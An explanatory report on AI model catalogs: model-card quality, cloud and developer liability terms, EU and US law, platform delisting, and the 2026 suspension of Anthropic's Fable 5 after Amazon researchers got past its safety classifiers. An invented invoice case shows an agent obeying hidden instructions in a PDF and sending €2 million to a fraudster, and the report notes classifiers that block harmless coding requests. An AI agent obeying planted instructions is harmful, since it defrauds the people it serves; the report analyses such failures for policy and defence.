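A model card can become out of date without any visible sign. Microsoft's direct entry for gpt-oss-120b is at version 4, but its main text doesn't explain what changed since version 1, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the weights changed or only the packaging. Customers can turn on automatic updates for some Foundry models, and those who do may end up using a version they never tested.

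Similar names also make it hard to tell which model an app uses. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus Overview* describes an updated model that handles agent tasks better and mixes languages less often than earlier ones. An app maker that declared "DeepSeek V3.1" could be using the original V3.1 or this update. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on Meta's models, advises people who report results to name the exact files and revision they used, and a catalog could do the same.

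A buyer learns less about a fine-tuned model if its card doesn't name the base model. Suppose a small company fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout on contracts and lists the result as its own "contract assistant", without mentioning Scout. A buyer couldn't look up Scout's training data or test results. A French software company might build the assistant into a product without learning that Meta's license for Scout excludes the company.

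The most common fault is giving scores without explaining how they were measured. The "Quality Index" of 0.79 in Microsoft's gpt-oss-20b entry means little unless the buyer knows which tests went into it. The method can also change a score considerably. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 88.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, when it reasoned at length before answering, and 49.8 when it didn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its score rose from 15.9 to 29.8 when it could search the web and run code. A card that gave only the higher figures would mislead a buyer who planned to use the faster, cheaper mode without tools.

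### Judging a card

A buyer can get most of the way with seven questions. All four gpt-oss-120b entries fail the fifth.

1. Can the customer request the exact version on the card, and turn off automatic updates?
2. Who wrote the card and when, and does it link to the developer's own documentation?
3. What is the base model, if there is one?
4. For each score, who ran the test, on which version and with what settings and tools?
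5. Which tasks does the model do badly?
6. Does the license cover the customer's country and intended use?
7. Which company runs the model, in which countries, and until when?

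## Who pays when a listed model does harm

If a business chooses a model after reading its model card and loses money when the model makes a mistake, how much it can recover depends mainly on its contracts. Cloud providers, developers and app makers write these contracts to exclude most of what they might otherwise owe. EU and US product liability laws cover few of the excluded losses, because these laws mainly protect people who are injured or whose property is damaged.

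### What the cloud contracts promise

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform. A liability cap limits how much one side can owe the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of someone else's claim, such as a lawsuit by a copyright owner.

The three big cloud providers all treat other companies' models as separate from their own products. Microsoft classes the partner and community models in Foundry as non-Microsoft products and accepts no responsibility for them. Google Cloud calls such models "Separate Offerings", and AWS calls them "Third-Party Content".

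| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of another company's model | Non-Microsoft product, if in the partner and community group | Third-Party Content, even if AWS sells it | Separate Offering |
| Cloud's warranty on that model | None | None | None |
| General liability cap | 12 months' fees for the product | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees, in the clause for Mexico |
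| Copyright indemnity for output | Azure OpenAI and paid Copilot products, with conditions | Amazon's own models and AI services | Google's own models and AI services |

These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones.

The company that sells a model isn't always its developer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, while AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen still counts as Third-Party Content and comes with its own license. A customer whose Qwen model fails will therefore have bought it from AWS, which gives no warranty on it, rather than from Alibaba.

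In its customer agreement, updated in June, AWS (2026) doesn't promise that third-party content will be error-free or "free of harmful components". Google's terms for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, also exclude a broad range of warranties, including that the services are fit for a particular use or free of errors. A cloud provider can therefore scan a model's files for malicious code without promising customers that the files contain none.

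AWS also excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and customers. For most other losses, it owes no more than the customer paid for the service at fault in the previous 12 months. For customers in the EU, neither the exclusions nor the cap applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* sets a similar 12-month liability cap for customers in Mexico, with a limit of $5,000 for free services. The cap may be irrelevant to claims over another company's model, because Google Cloud disclaims "all liability" arising from the use of Separate Offerings.

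Previews come with even less protection. In its December 2025 terms, Google Cloud (2025) limited its liability for them to the normal cap or $25,000, whichever was lower. It gave no indemnity and, unless it stated otherwise, no data processing terms. Previews are common in model catalogs, including among the models that Microsoft sells directly.

Customers may also have to compensate the cloud provider. If a third party sues AWS over a customer's use of its services, the customer must defend AWS and cover its losses, and AWS doesn't cap this obligation. In the EU, the customer doesn't have to cover losses that AWS caused through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

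The developer's own contract adds little protection for customers. Under the August 2025 terms in AWS's Bedrock collection, Anthropic provides Claude "as is", excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its liability for other losses at 12 months' fees. The cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent. Customers have to judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first.

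### The copyright exception

Cloud providers give customers much more protection against copyright claims, at least for the providers' own models. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that output from its listed AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay any judgment or settlement, with no cap. The list includes Amazon's Nova and Titan models but no third-party model on Bedrock.

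Google Cloud also names only its own models, including Gemini, Imagen and Veo. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment covers Azure OpenAI, so it protects customers who use some models another company developed. But Microsoft has a close commercial relationship with OpenAI and doesn't give the same protection for every model in Foundry.

A customer using Claude on Bedrock gets a copyright indemnity from Anthropic instead. Anthropic's liability cap doesn't apply to the indemnity, but the exclusions are broad. The indemnity doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining Claude or its output with technology that Anthropic didn't provide. Almost every business app combines a model with other software, so an app maker could end up arguing over which part caused the infringement.

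AWS also won't cover a copyright claim if the customer failed to turn on the available filters or ignored AWS's instructions. Google has a similar exclusion. These conditions give customers a financial reason to keep safeguards on, but only for copyright, because the indemnity doesn't cover other harms, such as a model leaking a contract or sending money to the wrong account.

### Responsibility for data

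The cloud provider has separate duties when a model handles personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A cloud provider that handles the data on the employer's instructions is a "processor". People can claim compensation from a processor if they suffer harm because it broke its own GDPR duties or ignored lawful instructions. The two companies can't remove that right by contract.

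As with Claude in Foundry, the cloud company that bills a customer isn't always the one that processes the customer's text. AWS processes the text when it runs Claude in Bedrock, but it also sells a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says customers of that service agree that Anthropic will process their content "outside of AWS in a location of their choosing".

Some products in Google's cloud marketplace need access to a customer's data. Under the marketplace's terms, a customer who buys or enables one of these products is instructing Google to share that data with the vendor.

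### What app marketplaces disclaim

Collaboration suites and app stores accept little responsibility for the apps they review. Salesforce, which owns Slack, doesn't warrant or support other companies' applications, even those it designates as certified. Apple requires app developers to accept responsibility for product claims. If a paid app doesn't meet its warranty, Apple may refund the purchase price, but where the law allows, it accepts no further warranty obligation.

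App makers may require their customers to follow terms set by the marketplace and the model's developer. Hyland, which makes document-management software, applies AWS's service terms and any terms set by the model's developer to models supplied through Bedrock (*Additional AI Terms*, 2026). An employer using Hyland's software could therefore have to follow the rules of companies it has never dealt with, without gaining a clear right to claim money from them.

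Some app makers try to keep people from treating their review as a guarantee. IPsoft, which sells automation software, prohibits customers from presenting AI output as "approved or vetted" by IPsoft.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems and software supplied through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

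The manufacturer is the main target of claims. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it into the product or had it connected. A model inside an app could well be such a component. A cloud provider that sells a model under its own brand could count as the manufacturer, because the directive covers companies that put their name on someone else's product.

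An online platform that only connects buyers with sellers has much less to fear. It can be liable only if all these conditions are met:

- The platform lets consumers buy from traders at a distance.
- An average consumer would think the product came from the platform itself, or from a trader under its control.
- The injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, such as the manufacturer or importer.
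- The platform fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

A catalog that sells only to businesses does not meet the first condition. A phone app store could meet it, but would usually avoid liability by naming a responsible company in time.

The directive also doesn't cover most business losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. A freelancer could claim for damage to a laptop used for both work and home, but not for the loss of client files on it. Purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account, don't qualify by themselves.

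Where the directive does apply, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. If a defective AI system in a medical device injured a patient, the 12-month cap in the developer's contract wouldn't limit the patient's claim. The cap might still affect how the companies split the cost afterward.

### Platforms under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't give businesses a general right to compensation. Its duties for a general-purpose model fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. A cloud platform therefore doesn't become a model's provider by listing it, but could by rebranding or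 substantially retraining it. Under the guidelines, substantial retraining generally means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Act has no distributor role for models. It defines a distributor as a company, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI *system* available in the EU. An app that uses a model to rank job applicants would be a high-risk system. Its distributor would have to check for the required conformity mark and instructions, and withhold the app if it had reason to think the app broke the rules.

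A marketplace that resells such an app on its own account is probably a distributor. It is less clear whether one that only hosts the vendor's listing is also a distributor, because it can argue that the vendor supplies the app.

The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly changed when these duties start. They delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as toys. They didn't add a category for model marketplaces. An agent that pays invoices would normally not be high-risk, so its distributor would not have to make these checks.

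The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, contact details and registration numbers before letting them sell, and to make reasonable efforts to check that the information is reliable. These rules apply only to platforms where consumers can buy from traders, so they cover the big phone app stores but not a catalog that sells only to businesses.

The same act protects hosts, including those that serve businesses, from liability for illegal information they store for others if they don't know about it or if they act quickly once they find out. That could protect a platform that displays a developer's false model card. It's a weaker defense for a cloud provider that runs the model, because the provider operates the service that produces the answers.

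A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on a company's fault easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so a business with a purely financial loss has to rely on its contracts and on national law.

### Marketplace liability in the United States

US courts disagree about whether an online marketplace is liable for defective goods that others sell on it. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery, taken the payment and controlled contact with the buyer. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon couldn't be strictly liable for a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the product and so wasn't a seller under Texas law.

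A cloud that runs a model and bills for it has at least as much control over the model as Amazon had over the battery. But both cases involved physical injury. Most US courts apply the "economic loss rule", which bars a buyer from using product liability law to recover a purely financial loss from a disappointing product. The buyer has to rely on its contract instead. The rule varies between states and has exceptions, but it would be a serious obstacle for most businesses.

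#### Whether Section 230 protects a host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It should cover a catalog that displays a developer's inaccurate model card much as it covers a website that displays a user's post.

Liability is harder to settle when a cloud provider runs another company's model. Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. The provider can argue that it only supplies computing power, while the developer's weights and the customer's prompt determine the answer. A claimant can reply that nobody had written the answer before the provider's machines produced it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it wasn't meant to cover generative AI, but courts aren't bound by their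 view.

Safety measures could complicate a cloud provider's defense. Microsoft adds a fixed safety prompt to some Grok models, and a claimant might argue that this makes Microsoft partly responsible for the output. That argument might fail because Section 230 also protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. Section 230 would matter less in the many business disputes that are about a broken promise or a wrong payment rather than publishing.

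#### Suppliers of AI components

Under traditional US product law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A developer that sells a general model to thousands of app makers can argue it had no part in designing any particular app. That defense is weaker for a developer whose engineers helped build the app.

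In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app, along with Google, in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge allowed her to pursue product liability claims, including one against Google as the maker of an AI component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. Because the case involved a death, the economic loss rule didn't bar her claims.

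In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied to companies that used it. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that a supplier can take on some of its customers' legal duties if its software does part of their work. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a cloud provider that only supplied the model behind such a tool.

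#### New laws and bills

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

Bills in Congress would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish model cards and design specifications.

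The RISE Act would give developers a stronger reason to document their models. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A misdirected payment of €2 million

This case and its fees are invented, but the cloud provider's and model developer's terms are real. A German manufacturer finds an invoice agent in its collaboration suite's marketplace. The agent reads suppliers' emails, updates their bank details and prepares a daily batch of payments. The vendor built the agent on Claude, which it buys through Amazon Bedrock.

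A fraudster sends the manufacturer a PDF disguised as a letter from a regular supplier. It contains hidden instructions to replace the supplier's bank details, which the agent follows. The next payment batch sends €2 million to the fraudster. By the time the real supplier asks for its money, the fraudster's account is empty, and the manufacturer still owes the supplier €2 million.

In the previous 12 months, the manufacturer paid the vendor €60,000. The vendor paid €90,000 for Claude and €30,000 for the AWS services that ran the agent. This example assumes that the vendor's own contract also has a cap of 12 months' fees.

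| Claim | Contractual cap | Share of the loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer against vendor | €60,000 | 3% | Proving that the vendor broke its contract |
| Vendor against Anthropic | €90,000 | 4.5% | Anthropic provides the model "as is" |
| Vendor against AWS | €30,000 | 1.5% | AWS gives no warranty on the model |
| Manufacturer against AWS or Anthropic | No contract | None | Little protection for purely financial loss outside a contract |

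The manufacturer's best claim is against the vendor. The vendor might argue that the €2 million loss was indirect, but paying the right account was the agent's main job, so a court could easily consider the loss direct. Even then, the vendor's liability cap would limit the manufacturer's recovery to €60,000, leaving it with a loss of €1.94 million. The manufacturer couldn't also claim up to Anthropic's and AWS's caps, because any money from them would go to the vendor.

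A German court might refuse to apply the vendor's cap. German law restricts standard terms even between businesses, and courts often reject limits that undermine a contract's central obligation. The vendor could then owe the full €2 million, or less if the manufacturer had been careless in releasing the payment. If it owed the full amount, the vendor could recover at most €120,000 from Anthropic and AWS combined and would have to pay the remaining €1.88 million itself. A small vendor without suitable insurance would probably go bankrupt, and the manufacturer might collect very little.

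The vendor would also struggle to show that Anthropic or AWS had broken a promise. Anthropic lets customers decide when a person should review the output, and the vendor had let the agent change bank details without review. Only proof of gross negligence or willful misconduct would lift AWS's liability cap, and a model following a hidden instruction would hardly be enough, since prompt injection is a well-known weakness of AI agents.

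Suing AWS directly could make things worse for the vendor, because AWS could ask the vendor to cover its losses from the lawsuit under the uncapped indemnity. The manufacturer couldn't rely on the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

The manufacturer's bank might also have to refund the money if the payment went astray because the bank failed to make a required check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a euro transfer matches the account. But business customers can opt out of these checks for batches of payments, and the agent prepared its payments in batches.

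Using another cloud wouldn't improve the result much. If the vendor had used Claude through Google's cloud, Google would have disclaimed all liability for the model. For its own agent services, Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions. It also excludes these actions from "Generated Output", so the copyright indemnity for output doesn't cover them. AWS has a preview service that lets agents make payments, and customers are solely responsible for any resulting transactions or payment disputes.

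Because the caps depend on the price of the service rather than on what it can do, a customer is most exposed to uncovered losses when it gives a cheap agent access to a large bank account. The manufacturer would have had to spend €2 million a year on the agent for the vendor's cap to cover this one payment.

### Whether more liability would improve vetting

The case for making platforms pay more starts from the idea that they can prevent losses most cheaply. A cloud provider can test a model once for thousands of customers, most of whom would never test it themselves. But the provider gets little of the benefit. Suppose a testing program costs €300,000 a year and prevents one loss like the manufacturer's every two years, saving customers an average of €1 million a year. If the provider could never owe more than €30,000 per loss, the program would save it only €15,000 a year in liability.

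A cloud provider has other reasons to test the models it lists, such as protecting its reputation and keeping large customers. These reasons are strongest for failures that make the news. If a manufacturer quietly settles a bank-details fraud with a small app vendor, the cloud provider's reputation suffers little.

Opponents can argue that full liability could cost the cloud more than it earns from a customer. Platforms took roughly 16% of Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025. At that rate, the cloud would keep €14,400 of the €90,000 that the invoice vendor spends on Claude. If the vendor had a 1% chance each year of causing a €2 million loss, full liability would cost the cloud an average of €20,000 a year. The cloud would have to raise its price, get the developer to promise repayment, or drop the model.

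Large developers could afford to make that promise. The makers of many open-weight models couldn't, or would have no reason to, since they may earn nothing from the catalog. Clouds would probably drop those models first, and some customers would then download the weights and run them without any platform's checks. The draft US order on liability for hosting Chinese models could have the same effect.

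Greater liability also wouldn't help a cloud provider catch failures that no existing test detects. The provider might run thousands of sample invoices through a model and never try the wording that fooled the agent. The manufacturer could have stopped the fraud by phoning the supplier before accepting new bank details, and the vendor could have required the call in its software. If the cloud provider had to pay for every loss, the manufacturer and the vendor would have less reason to take such precautions.

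Badly designed liability rules could discourage testing. If a platform were liable only for dangers it knew about, it could reduce its legal risk by not testing for them. Microsoft's blunt warnings about Grok are useful to customers, but a claimant could also use them to show that Microsoft knew the model was risky when listing it, so its lawyers might prefer a vaguer catalog entry.

Earlier cases offer some support to both sides. In 2018 Congress made websites more liable for content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its US personals section instead of trying to vet every advertisement. Amazon kept its marketplace open when it faced lawsuits over defective goods, though it had far more to lose by closing than Craigslist did. In 2021, after the ruling on the exploding battery, it began paying valid injury and property claims of up to $1,000 itself and tightened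 its insurance requirements for sellers.

The copyright indemnities are probably the best guide to how clouds would respond to liability. Amazon and Google accept large risks for models they trained themselves, on conditions that keep customers' filters on, but they don't accept the same risks for models whose training they didn't control. Making clouds liable for things they do control, such as the authenticity of their files or the accuracy of their claims about testing, would therefore probably lead to better checks. If they were liable for every wrong answer from every listed model, they would mostly respond by listing fewer models, while keeping those from the largest developers.

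## Monitoring a listed model and withdrawing it

Customers can recover little after a loss, so they need someone to notice a faulty model early and switch it off. Platforms do some of this, and Slack publishes its procedure in detail. But the best-known withdrawal so far, in June 2026, began when a cloud provider's researchers found a weakness in another company's model and the US government ordered the developer to act.

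### What platforms watch after listing

Slack looks mainly for signs that an app is broken or neglected. It may contact a developer if customers complain, if more of them uninstall the app, if the app produces many errors, or if its support or privacy links stop working. Slack can also do an advanced security review at any time, in addition to its regular audits.

Slack couldn't tell from error counts that the meeting-notes app had started inventing decisions, so it would probably learn of the problem only if customers noticed and complained.

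Slack's rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. If anyone exposes or steals users' data through an app, the developer must immediately tell Slack and everyone affected. Slack also threatens harsher penalties for developers who fail an audit before admitting a problem. But these rules are about data and security, so a developer that discovered its model was giving wrong answers might not have to tell anyone. Microsoft requires Teams apps to let users report harmful AI output, but the reports go to the developer.

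Amazon and Microsoft record usage for billing and run automated abuse detection on models they host, but the detection is designed to catch customers who misuse a model rather than problems with the model itself. Google scans daily for Hugging Face models with missing authors, which is closer to monitoring the catalog.

The endpoint operator can monitor use more closely if customers let it keep their text. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this had "real costs" for the company's relations with customers. An employer that had approved earlier Claude models because Anthropic kept none of its data would have had to reconsider.

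### Warnings, removal and appeals

Slack's response depends on the problem and on whether the developer answers its messages.

| Problem | What Slack may do | Warning to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, frequent errors, rising uninstalls or broken support links | Contact the developer, then delist the app if there is no reply | Yes; the second message comes with the delisting |
| Nobody uses the app | Delist it | Yes |
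| Broken landing page or installation, apparent abandonment, or a substantial change without a new review | Delist it immediately | None beforehand |
| No reply about a security issue | Revoke the app's access | Slack has already tried to make contact |
| Breach of the developer policy | Delist the app, revoke its access, suspend the developer, notify users or take legal action | At Slack's discretion |

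After Slack removes an app from its marketplace, an employer that has already installed it may be able to keep using it until Slack revokes the app's tokens, the digital keys that let it read and post messages. Slack lists notifying users among its possible sanctions but doesn't promise to do it every time, so an employer could keep using the app without knowing about the removal.

A delisted developer can return to the marketplace once Slack confirms that the problem is fixed. Slack doesn't describe a way to appeal in its submission guidelines or its developer policy. Among the phone app stores, Apple has an App Review Board for developers who dispute a decision, and Google Play also lets developers appeal. Google treats suspension as more serious than removal, which a developer can reverse by submitting a version of the app that follows the rules.

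EU law may give some Slack developers a right to complain. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain why they removed material and to accept complaints about the decision for at least six months. A public app listing probably counts as such material. Developers in the cloud catalogs depend more on their agreements with the provider.

### Planned retirement and emergency withdrawal

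Most models leave a catalog because something newer has replaced them, and the endpoint operator normally announces the retirement date in advance.

Slack also tells app makers who retire an app to remove the listing, contact customers "where appropriate" and revoke the app's tokens. Within 14 business days, they must delete the data they obtained through Slack.

In an emergency, customers may get no notice. The operator may not have had any either, and may be unable to say whether or when the model will return. This happened to customers of Anthropic's two newest models on June 12.

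### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing.

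Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

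Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon afterward. The officials decided to block access to the models, and President Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Amazon wouldn't confirm that it had tested the model, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers.

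The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that officials had also received reports of successful jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

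The Commerce Department didn't publish the legal basis for the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign customers' use of online software.

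#### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government used export controls as a last resort.

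Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying on June 12 that the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

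Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30, after more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. It said that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw, which the June 12 statement hadn't mentioned. But Anthropic had tested at least eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The order didn't restrict access to any of them.

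Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, largely agreed with Anthropic after reading a copy of the research it had shared. She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had used known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, and had found nothing new in real software. She called the order an overreaction to a misreading of the paper, and said that defenders need to use AI models in this way.

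This evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers got out of Fable 5, but it is weaker evidence about what someone else could have got with the same technique. A jailbreak that reveals an easy flaw might also reveal a hard one, and an official who knew what Mythos could do had reason to worry about that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The public can't check this, because neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published the full research.

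The government's motives were also in dispute. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by publicly describing how dangerous Mythos was.

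Withdrawing the models also had a security drawback. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems.

#### How the models came back

The government let Mythos 5 return first, approving access for a set of US organizations on June 26. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this group as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

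Customers of the cloud catalogs had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", but gave no date. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic described the model as available to all users worldwide.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new techniques.

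In a later, broader test, the nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while an attacker could get this help from Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result doesn't settle how resistant the June 9 version was.

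The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the substitution. A software company that had tested its product only with Fable 5 would now be giving its customers some answers from Opus 4.8, and the share of those answers could change whenever Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

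#### Amazon's part in the case

Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold Claude through Bedrock, but it also sold its own competing Nova models. After its researchers' work led to the suspension, Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. It then joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common way to judge future jailbreaks. Amazon stood to lose revenue from the suspension, which makes its report somewhat more credible, though its competing Nova models make that less clear.

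The government cut off all access to Fable 5 at once by sending its order to Anthropic, whereas removing the model from Bedrock would have closed only one route to it.

Amazon's researchers may not have needed a cloud host's special access, because they got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, which any capable customer could have tried. But few customers could have taken the result to the Treasury Secretary within three days of the model's release.

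Most people who find a jailbreak have to rely on the developer to fix it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report one. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, but he still finds that developers dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

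### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how to measure what they were arguing about. Anthropic's post on its safeguards included an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
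| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

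The scorer adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer can then raise the level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a problem that nobody can fix soon or a jailbreak that has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without being scored on anything else. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

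By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same. If it made a cyber weapon work, as Sacks said, it would score much higher. The scale would have narrowed the argument, though not ended it, to a question both sides could test: what could an attacker do with Fable 5 that they couldn't already do with something else?

Measuring against existing tools also has a drawback, because each release of a model with weak safeguards raises the baseline and lowers the scores of jailbreaks in other models. If all the leading models would help with a kind of attack, a jailbreak that unlocked it in any one of them would score zero, even though the attack would be as harmful as before.

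Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help in judging a model that leaked contracts or misread invoices.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's earlier draft. The system is still a proposal, and a high score would not by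 itself oblige a cloud provider to withdraw a model.

### What a customer needs beforehand

A business that depended on Fable 5 had no time to prepare on the evening of June 12. The simplest protection would have been a second model it had already tested.

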